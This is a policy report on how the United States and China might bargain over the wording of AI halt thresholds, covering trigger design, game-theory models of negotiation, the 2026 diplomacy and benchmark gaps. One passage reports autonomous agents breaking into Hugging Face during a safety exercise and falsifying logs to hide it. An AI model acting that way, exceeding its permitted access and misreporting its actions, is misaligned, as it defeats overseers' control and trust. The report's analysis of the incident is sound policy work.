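# How states could shape the definitions of AI halt thresholds to favor their own programs

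## What is an AI halt threshold, and what must be defined before it can work?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published proposals for international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several include a halt threshold, a level of AI development at which the agreement obliges a state or developer to stop or restrict work on more powerful systems. Some proposals use a capability trigger, which is something an AI system can do, such as completing a network attack without human help. Others use a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer chip carries out. No state has signed such an agreement and, as far as public reporting shows in December 2026, no governments are formally negotiating one, so any account of how a halt would work in practice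 rests partly on inference.

Unlike a ban that takes effect on signature, a halt threshold lets the parties keep developing AI until evidence they have agreed on in advance requires them to stop. This appeals to governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is today, because they may still agree on what would change their minds. But someone has to specify that evidence in words and numbers that a foreign ministry, a testing laboratory and a company's lawyers will all read the same way.

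The proposals differ widely in what they would stop. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares those published from 2023 on. Most set a compute threshold above which developers would have to meet testing, security and management requirements before going further. Some add a higher threshold above which only a single international laboratory could work, and a few add an outright ban. For instance, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

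Compute thresholds are popular because they are practical. Training a large model takes many specialized chips, few companies make those chips, and a regulator can estimate the FLOP before the model exists. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more computation to train them, and that tendency can weaken. A capability trigger targets the danger directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has built and tested it, and by then the thing the parties wanted to prevent may already exist. PauseAI, a campaign group, included capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4" (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) in its proposed threshold, but conceded that capabilities are hard to predict and that the clause might be hard to enforce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, set the limits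 in its own draft agreement in FLOP.

An agreement must also settle who stops. Under a national halt, only the state whose developer crossed the threshold must stop. Under a collective halt, all parties must stop once any one of them crosses it. Suppose the most advanced American developer meets a definition in March and the most advanced Chinese developer meets it in November. A national halt would stop the American developer in March and give its Chinese rival eight months to catch up. A collective halt would stop both in March and preserve the American lead. If the definition were reworded so that the Chinese developer met it first, in January, a national halt would fall on China instead.

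### One trigger, taken apart

A halt agreement might use a trigger that sounds plain: an AI system "can carry out a cyberattack unaided". In 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by the US government broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own) built with OpenAI's models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents did this during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to conceal it. Most people would say this met the trigger, but a government facing a halt could object on at least eight points, each corresponding to a choice that negotiators either made or forgot to make. The wordings below are invented for illustration, since no such text exists.

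| Choice | A wording that more systems would meet | A wording that fewer systems would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Attacks on any computer network | Attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
| Capability | Breaks in without step-by-step instructions | Also picks the target, stays hidden and does damage |
| Test | Any documented event, including a real break-in | Only an agreed set of tasks, run by an accredited body |
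| Pass mark | One success | Success in at least half of all attempts |
| Conditions of testing | Safeguards off, best available tools, large budget | The product as the public can buy it |
| What counts as one model | Everything built on the same trained network, including groups of agents | A single copy without outside tools |
| Whose model it is | Any state where the developer has offices, staff or chips | Only the state where the developer has its headquarters |
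| What must stop | All training and use at that level | Public release of the model concerned |

A delegation could spend weeks debating the word "unaided." People designed the exercise those agents ran in and supplied the computers. If that counts as aid, no system will ever meet the trigger. If it does not, a model that a criminal directs to attack a bank probably meets it too, even though a person chose the bank.

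The test and its scoring rule together make up the metric. The researcher Luca Righetti has described a problem negotiators face in choosing one: a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti suggests working backward from evidence that policymakers and the public would find indisputable, such as a randomized controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Few governments could dismiss such a result, but it would be a poor early warning because the trial requires a working model and months of work with human participants.

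Righetti assumes that policymakers would have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would instead require developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries do, although they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. An inconclusive test would therefore stop work if the burden of proof were on the developer, but not if it were on the regulator.

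A halt threshold must also define elicitation, the effort, tools and prompting that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompt alone can shift a system's score significantly. Some developers claim that they get better performance out of their own models than outsiders can. If a halt agreement left elicitation undefined, the developer who tested hardest would appear to cross the threshold first, so developers would have a reason to test carelessly.

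What counts as one model is hard to define because companies keep refining a model and connecting it to tools after the expensive first round of training. Researchers disagree on whether a FLOP count should include that later work or the computation a model uses when it answers. A model's nationality can also be hard to define. Chinese organizations can rent advanced chips in data centers outside China, a practice that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A model trained on those chips has a Chinese developer but was trained in another country. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can download and modify it. In August 2026, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce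 urgent AI risks* still listed the approach to open-source models among the unresolved issues for talks between the two governments.

Finally, the parties have to define what the halted side must stop doing, and for how long. If only training is halted, a company can still sell its existing models, and if only public release is halted, the company or an army can still use the model. Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" line "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", which would require someone to declare them adequate. The Chinese scholar Liu Chong has proposed graded responses instead of a single stop. The agreement also needs a rule on grandfathering, the exemption of models that existed before it took effect. Under a generous exemption, a state whose developer already has the capability on the day of signing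 might never be counted as crossing the threshold with that model.

### Self-serving definitions and sincere fears

A self-serving definition is one that a state chooses because it changes the order in which countries cross the threshold, rather than because it tracks danger better. An evaluator with access to both countries' best models can run them through two rival tests and see whether the order changes. Specialists can use evidence to argue about which test is the better indicator of real harm. It is harder to establish why a delegation preferred one test, because it will always have a safety argument ready, and that argument may well be true.

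States fear different risks from AI. War on the Rocks (2026), a defense analysis outlet, noted that China views AI's risks in terms of regime and party security as well as international security. A Chinese proposal to make mass persuasion a halt trigger could therefore be sincere and still stop American developers first, if they led in persuasion. The proposal would also have scholarly support, since a widely cited list of dangerous capabilities, reproduced by Scholefield and colleagues, includes persuasion, manipulation and political strategy alongside offensive hacking.

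American officials, too, can have sincere reasons for positions that favor their own country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks with Beijing, said in November that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. An official who saw that lead as a safety measure could, in good faith, choose threshold wording that would halt China first.

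The fears also overlap, which makes it even harder to infer a motive from a list. One Chinese expert, quoted in June 2026 by the newsletter aisafetychina, put hacking and biological attacks by non-state groups among the most pressing risks and warned that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An American negotiator could have said the same. A state's conduct over time would be better evidence. If new test results show that its own developer would now cross the threshold first, and its delegation still backs the same wording, it probably chose that wording because of the danger. If the delegation proposes a different test soon after the results, it will have a harder time arguing that danger was the reason.

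### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, ended their review with a proposal of their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It combines a compute threshold with audits that can lead to a pause. It would work like this:

1. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, set a compute threshold, decide how to count toward it, and revise it.
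2. Institutes or other public bodies audit every model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They get more than an ordinary user's access, and may examine the model's inner workings.
3. The institutes must be convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.
4. If they find that it does, the states that have joined the treaty ensure that its development pauses.

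The proposal also includes audits of each developer's security and management, reports by cloud companies on how much computing their customers use, and monitoring of the chip trade. It would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Its proposers think it would work only if both the United States and China took part. Unlike several plans they reviewed, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

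The FLOP figure in this design is only an "initial filter" that determines which models the institutes examine. A halt depends on the institutes finding unacceptable risk. In the terms above, the proposal applies a broad capability trigger to models that exceed a compute threshold. The pause seems to cover only the model that fails, since no provision requires other developers to stop. That would make it a narrow form of national halt.

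This arrangement has an advantage over a fixed list of forbidden capabilities, because the institutes can update their tests as the science improves. They would need to, since the UK's institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. But this flexibility also means that the proposal leaves most of the eight choices for officials to make later. Even the compute filter is unsettled. Existing proposals for international compute thresholds run from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (PauseAI), a ten-thousandfold range, and suggestions for how often to revise them run from once a year to every couple of months.

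Another difficulty is who decides whether a risk is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive evaluations only on models developed in their own jurisdiction, so each state would have to accept the others' results. They suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but the institutes would still decide whether a risk is unacceptable. By their account, China had no official national institute in early 2025, but researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. If American institutes judged American models and Chinese bodies judged Chinese ones, they could come to interpret "unacceptable" differently even if no diplomat disputed the treaty's wording.

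### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Washington and Beijing have talked about AI through much of 2026, but none of the results sets a halt threshold. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described the Lima statement as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of US administration, and Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks.

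The consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the first session of the US-China AI talks would try to settle basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. No public text shows that the two countries have done so. When Xi visited the White House in September, they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

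*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on "artificial superintelligence". She presumably did not mean to ban chatbots, but the phrase would cover them under the administration's usage.

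The incident channel comes closest to needing a threshold. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it. Triolo told VOA in October that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. The Hugging Face break-in easily fits Triolo's description but may not fit Chan's. For the incident channel, that difference affects only whether one government notifies the other. In a halt agreement,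 it would decide whether a country's leading developer had to stop work. War on the Rocks judged that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control.

Ahead of the next summit, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange, if it happens, would give the two governments a chance to compare their metrics. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

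The main AI result of the Shenzhen talks became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule covers every military decision, while the second covers only large operations. VOA reported in late November that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still had to decide which operations count as major. In the Chinese account, which HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* summarized in Romanian, Xi said more generally that the two countries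 should make sure AI always remains under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that a day after the meeting the United States had published no account of its own.

A binding halt looks remote for now. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, which Trump has said Xi will attend (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Reuters expected that meeting to take up unfinished business on tariff cuts and the trade truce.

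## Why would states bargain over the definition?

Governments that wanted a halt would still have to agree on its terms. The cyberattack trigger described earlier involves eight choices, and even if each had only two options, negotiators would face 256 possible treaties. Both sides might prefer most of these to no treaty and still disagree about which to sign.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal site Just Security, that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, the two governments have a reason to negotiate, but they might not settle quickly, because a state can benefit from restraint and still do much better under one version of it than another. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly with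 examples from trade, telecommunications and nuclear weapons.

### Agreeing on the goal, fighting over the terms

Game theorists have a standard puzzle for this kind of bargaining. Two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. Each would rather go to the other's choice together than to their own alone. They disagree only about where to go, and whoever minds an evening alone less can hold out longer. Henry Farrell describes the general form of the game in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (2024), and notes that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

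Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) applied the idea to radio, telecommunications and satellites. Many of his colleagues explained failed cooperation the way economists explain market failure. In their view, states miss a deal that would benefit everyone because they lack information or cannot monitor one another, and a well-designed institution can fix this. Krasner thought communications rarely worked that way. States agreed on what they wanted to avoid but disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no state can gain unless another loses, so clever drafting does not help.

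His cases differed in how much was at stake in the choice. Before the 1970s, states divided up the radio spectrum with little conflict because they mainly wanted to avoid results that all of them disliked. New technologies then gave some states new interests and strength, and they began to fight over shares. The outcome depended mostly on bargaining power. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), power was very uneven and states did not agree even on basic principles, so no international regime formed and the stronger states did as they pleased.

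If AI is similar to radio, the wording of a threshold would depend more on power than on test results, and a state whose developers had gained ground would ask to renegotiate it. But James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that Krasner asked whether states mostly struggle to choose a deal or to prevent cheating, when nearly every agreement involves both problems. Radio agreements are also easier to enforce, because a state that ignores the frequency plan soon suffers interference itself. A developer that secretly trained past a halt threshold would suffer no comparable harm.

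### Why lasting agreements are harder to reach

Fearon's model has two stages. In the first, two states choose between two possible deals. Each prefers a different one, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, and while they wait, both lose out by having no deal. Once one gives in, they move to an enforcement stage, where each could gain by cheating until the other noticed. Cooperation lasts if both care enough about the future to fear retaliation.

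Earlier scholars had concluded that states find it easier to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon agreed about enforcement but reached the opposite conclusion about bargaining. If a deal will last for decades, getting the better version is worth a great deal, and a few more months of waiting cost little by comparison, so both sides hold out longer. When the states do not settle at once, the average wait in his model is:

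Expected delay = (x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x is what the first state gets from the deal it prefers, and y is what it gets from the other deal, each on a scale from 0 to 1. c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal. The discount rate, r, is how much less a government values a benefit that arrives a year later.

In Fearon's example, the two deals are as far apart as possible (x = 1, y = 0), each state's cost of having no deal is 5, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. The formula gives an average wait of one year and about a 63 percent chance of settling within the first year. If leaders discount the future by 5 percent, the average wait doubles to two years and the chance of settling within the first year falls to about 39 percent. If the discount rate stays at 10 percent but the deals are half as far apart, the average wait is under six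 months.

A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power for a generation would care a lot about the wording of a threshold meant to last. Two such governments could both sincerely want a halt and still bargain over the wording for years. An alarming accident would encourage them to settle sooner by making it more dangerous to have no deal. An expiry date would also help, since in Fearon's account states reach agreement faster when it will govern a shorter period.

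In the model, the state that loses less from having no deal tends to hold out longer and get its way, which Fearon took as support for Krasner. Neither side knows for certain how much the other would lose, so a state can hold out to show that it would lose little. This implies that a government weakens its bargaining position by speaking openly about how much it fears AI and strengthens it by seeming unworried.

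Trade talks fit this account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon also described the question of which missiles to include as one of the main obstacles to the 1972 SALT I nuclear agreement.

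Fearon acknowledged that his model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals exist. Negotiators can usually compromise, for example by setting a pass mark of 85 when one side wants 80 and the other wants 90. In economists' models with many possible deals, the two sides usually agree at once if both know everything, but long standoffs can occur if they don't. Fearon also had no good way to measure discount rates, so he used how long states expected an agreement to last as a rough substitute.

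States rarely start serious talks on a deal they think they could never enforce, so a scholar who studies real negotiations will see plenty of hard bargaining and little worry about cheating. Daniel Drezner (2000) looked at multilateral economic sanctions and concluded that problems with enforcement, not bargaining, undermined them. Private firms broke the sanctions for profit, and governments backslid. An AI halt might resemble sanctions more than a trade round, because it would require private companies to give up a very large business.

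### Inspection, and arms control as competition

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed an explanation for why states so rarely agree to control arms. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but monitoring that reveals too much can leave the inspected state open to attack. Where no level of inspection meets both needs, the states keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

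When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would not use inspections to spy, Khrushchev replied, as Fearon quotes him, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." With AI, the worry would be that inspectors who can check whether a model falls short of a threshold can also learn how its developer built it and where it is weak. A state could therefore have an honest security reason to prefer a threshold that needs little inspection, even if that threshold also happened to halt its rival first.

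Coe and Vaynman's argument addresses whether a deal is possible more than which deal states choose. Fearon's reading of the 1950s also suggests that states can use monitoring problems as cover for not wanting a deal. Washington said it could not accept arms limits without inspections, but several historians he cites found that important officials preferred to keep building weapons regardless. Satellites later solved much of the monitoring problem, but Washington and Moscow kept arguing about terms.

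The historian John Maurer has argued that governments also use arms control to compete, by seeking limits on the weapons in which a rival is strong while leaving themselves free to build what they expect to be better at. His main case is the Nixon administration's approach to the SALT talks. Fearon describes similar thinking by Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who supported the 1955 "Open Skies" plan for aerial inspection because it would relieve public pressure for arms control while the United States ran an arms race in which it was doing well. He wrote that June that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the bargaining power this gave Washington "should not be cheaply relinquished."

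Maurer's thesis is hard to prove for a government as a whole. Officials can support the same limit because they want an advantage, want to save money or fear war, and the records of their motives usually become public decades later. The thesis also needs an explanation of why the rival signs. A self-serving definition of an AI threshold raises the same question, and simple arithmetic helps to answer it.

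### Two states and two domains

Suppose two states, A and B, each have a leading AI system, and testers score both systems on cyberattack and robotics. The numbers here are invented. A's system scores 60 in cyberattack and 40 in robotics, while B's scores 50 in cyberattack and 60 in robotics. Both systems gain 2 points a month in each domain, and the pass mark is 80.

If the trigger covers only cyber, A needs 20 more points and crosses in month 10, while B needs 30 and crosses in month 15. If it covers only robotics, A needs 40 points and crosses in month 20, while B needs 20 and crosses in month 10. If passing in either domain is enough, A crosses through cyber and B through robotics, both in month 10.

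If the either-domain trigger stays but the cyber mark rises to 90, A does not reach that mark until month 15. B still crosses through robotics in month 10, so B is now first by 5 months, although neither state's system has changed. The order changes only because the trigger offers a second route. Under a cyber-only trigger, a mark of 90 would delay both states by 5 months and leave A first. A's delegation could defend the higher mark by arguing that a score of 80 does not correspond to a real attack.

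How much a state loses by crossing the threshold first depends on which states have to stop. The table assumes that once a state stops, it makes no further gains in either domain and does not restart.

| Trigger | A crosses | B crosses | Final scores under a national halt (cyber, robotics) | Final scores under a collective halt (cyber, robotics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber at 80 | Month 10 | Month 15 | A: 80, 60; B: 80, 90 | A: 80, 60; B: 70, 80 |
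| Robotics at 80 | Month 20 | Month 10 | A: 100, 80; B: 70, 80 | A: 80, 60; B: 70, 80 |
| Either at 80 | Month 10 | Month 10 | A: 80, 60; B: 70, 80 | A: 80, 60; B: 70, 80 |
| Cyber at 90 or robotics at 80 | Month 15 | Month 10 | A: 90, 70; B: 70, 80 | A: 80, 60; B: 70, 80 |

Under a national halt with the cyber-only trigger, A stops in month 10 and B keeps working for 5 more months. B gains 10 points in each domain, which erases A's lead in cyber and widens B's lead in robotics from 20 points to 30. The robotics-only trigger hurts B twice as much as the cyber-only trigger hurts A, because A works alone for 10 months. A ends that period 30 points ahead in cyber and level in robotics. Each state therefore wants the trigger to cover the field in which the other is stronger, and A would readily accept the fourth row if it could not get the second.

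Under a collective halt, the final scores are the same in all four rows because the first state to cross always does so in month 10, and both stop then. Both states keep the leads they had at signing, 10 points in cyber for A and 20 points in robotics for B, so neither delegation gains by arguing over which of the four triggers to adopt. In Fearon's formula, x and y are equal and the expected delay is zero.

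That result depends on both states improving at the same speed. Suppose instead that B gains 3 points a month in cyber while A still gains 2, and that the trigger covers only cyber. With a pass mark of 70, a collective halt would come in month 5, with A ahead by 70 to 65. With a mark of 80, both would reach it in month 10. With a mark of 90, B would reach it first, soon after month 13, when A stood at about 87. Under a collective halt, then, the state that is ahead wants a low mark so that everyone stops early, and the state that is catching up wants a high mark so that they stop late.

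Crossing the threshold first can be an advantage under a collective halt. If the halt comes when state A has reached the cyber threshold of 80 and state B is at 70, A is the only state with the capability the treaty was meant to contain, and B has promised not to develop it. The two states would therefore have reason to bargain over the halting rule before they discuss any test.

### The limit: the other side has to sign

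A cannot simply write the second row of the table into a treaty with a national halt, because B would lose 20 points to A in each domain and has specialists who can work that out. How much B will accept depends on how bad it thinks the alternative is. If B's government considers escaping an unrestricted race to be worth 15 points of relative position, it would accept the fourth row, where it loses 10 points, and reject the second, where it loses 20. A can therefore tilt the definition only until B would rather have no agreement. In 2026 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about US-China AI talks, saying that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

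The limit still applies after states sign the agreement. In Fearon's model, a lopsided agreement is harder to enforce than an even one because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break it. A state that would suffer badly without the agreement has less reason to break it.

A could widen the range of definitions B would accept by offering a side payment, which makes the deal more attractive to B, or by making a threat, which makes having no deal less attractive. If B values escaping the race at 15 points, a concession in trade or technology worth a little more than 5 points would get B to accept the robotics-only trigger. A threat that made the race look 5 points worse to B would have the same effect.

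*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, October 2026) argues that China will not agree to a "pacing" deal, one that slows frontier AI development, if the deal puts China permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In the worked example, a collective halt leaves B permanently second in cyber, which suggests why a rule that looks evenhanded might still be unacceptable. Goldstein and Salib's earlier paper, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), suggested a way around this problem by proposing that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If both states owned the leading system, a definition could not stop one of them and spare the other, at least at the frontier.

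Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. He argued that if Washington loosened its export controls on AI chips, it would have to hope that China kept its side of the bargain and did not use its new capabilities against the United States. He preferred "maximum pressure", meaning tighter controls that might stretch the American lead from eight months, by his estimate, to eighteen or twenty-four. He thought a Chinese government that far behind would see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest, and would comply with an agreement for fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

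The two-state example illustrates a problem with McGuire's plan. Pressure makes having no deal worse for China, but it also makes a collective halt worse, because the halt would freeze a wider gap. The plan works better with an agreement that mainly binds the United States, but Washington has little reason to offer one from a position of strength. McGuire also listed a third possibility, waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to change minds in Beijing, but rejected it as a gamble on disaster.

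Washington has some of this leverage and uses it cautiously. The November export rule on overseas data centers, which the Trump administration issued just before the Shenzhen meeting, also added license requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* described the rule as an attempt to tighten weak controls without antagonizing China too much. It also recalled that China's retaliation made Trump back down from the trade war he started in 2025. A threat to throttle Chinese AI would invite similar retaliation. GZERO expected Congress to add further export controls to the annual defense bill, which would make it harder for a president to offer looser controls as a concession.

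### What each side suspects

Current or former officials of both governments already say that the other would use AI limits for advantage. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. McGuire similarly said that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about chips.

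Chinese suspicion of arms control draws on a reading of the Cold War. According to McGuire, leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have claimed that Soviet concessions in such talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a similar view from a meeting in Beijing. Its writer remarked that the two superpowers had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, and his Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

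In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, gave Beijing a new reason for suspicion when he called on the industry to slow frontier development. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, noted that he paired the call with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), so that democracies would keep as large a lead as possible. The article argued that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the United States still led. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it a Cold War playbook.

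American sceptics suspect the reverse. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) claims that China strongly favors international AI arms control for two reasons. First, it says, China intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party ensures that nobody in China obeys it. Second, China is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains overall if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

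Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, is also wary. He told the Los Angeles Times that China's lag was not a strategic choice, and that leaders of its top laboratories had complained publicly of a shortage of computing power. The newspaper described a pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions, and cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization as an example. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the time that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

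R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written the week before the May summit, argued more generally against binding limits. When cheating is hard to detect, a party that honors an agreement falls behind one that cheats, and AI has no measure like the warship tonnage used in naval treaties. If the United States restrained its own companies, other countries could use the time to catch up or overtake them. The institute did support continued talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels.

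Much of this is weak evidence of what Beijing wants. Sullivan, Remler and McGuire are all former American officials describing the other side, and this report relies on McGuire's summary even for the military writings. The public Chinese reactions to Amodei are more direct, but a foreign ministry can dismiss a proposal as a bargaining tactic. Fearon's model implies that a government that seems unafraid of AI can expect better terms. The cool reception the Americans got in Geneva could have been tactical or sincere.

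The suspicions also seem to contradict each other. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to welcome limits, while McGuire, like Goldstein and Salib, expects it to refuse them. Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between a national and a collective halt, since China could reasonably favor a national halt that American companies triggered but refuse a collective one. If China signed a collective halt and secretly ignored it, as Dodge and Hochberg fear, only the United States would stop, just as in a national halt.

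The United States and China disagree about what the AI race is about, according to the Los Angeles Times. The big American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, although the term has no common definition. Chinese policy puts more weight on applying AI in factories, robots and services. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that people in the American AI world find this so hard to believe that they wonder whether China is hiding an AGI program "in the mountains somewhere", though most insiders take the stated priorities as real. Under a national halt, a threshold based only on AGI would suit Beijing. If China is not trying to build AGI, the threshold would barely constrain it, and if it is trying but lags as far behind as Remler believes, American companies would still reach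 the threshold first.

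## Which capabilities would each country want on the list?

In the example of states A and B, a national halt gave each state a reason to want the trigger in the field where the other was stronger. American and Chinese negotiators would have the same reason, and they could use real test scores. Government institutes and private researchers have tested leading models from both countries, and in every kind of software skill they have measured, the best American model does better than the best Chinese one or about as well. Almost any capability trigger would therefore halt an American developer first, and the two sides would be arguing over how many months later a Chinese developer would have to halt.

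If Washington wanted a threshold that China would cross first, it would have to base it on something other than test scores, perhaps on how Chinese companies publish their models, or on machines such as drones.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combined many tests into one index and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a similar gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the test tasks it solved, and V4 came out about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

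That average covers large differences between fields. CAISI also ran GPT-5.5, then the newest OpenAI model, on the same tests:

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 285 difficult security challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, partly secret puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Software | PortBench, a secret test of rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
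| Software | SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs | 81% | 74% |
| Science | FrontierScience, expert-level problems | 79% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA, graduate-level questions | 96% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024, a student competition | 96% | 96% |

The models may be further apart than some of the lower rows suggest, because a test on which both score above 90 percent leaves little room for either to show a lead. The gap was smaller on the tests DeepSeek chose, where V4 looked about as capable as American models only two months older. But DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

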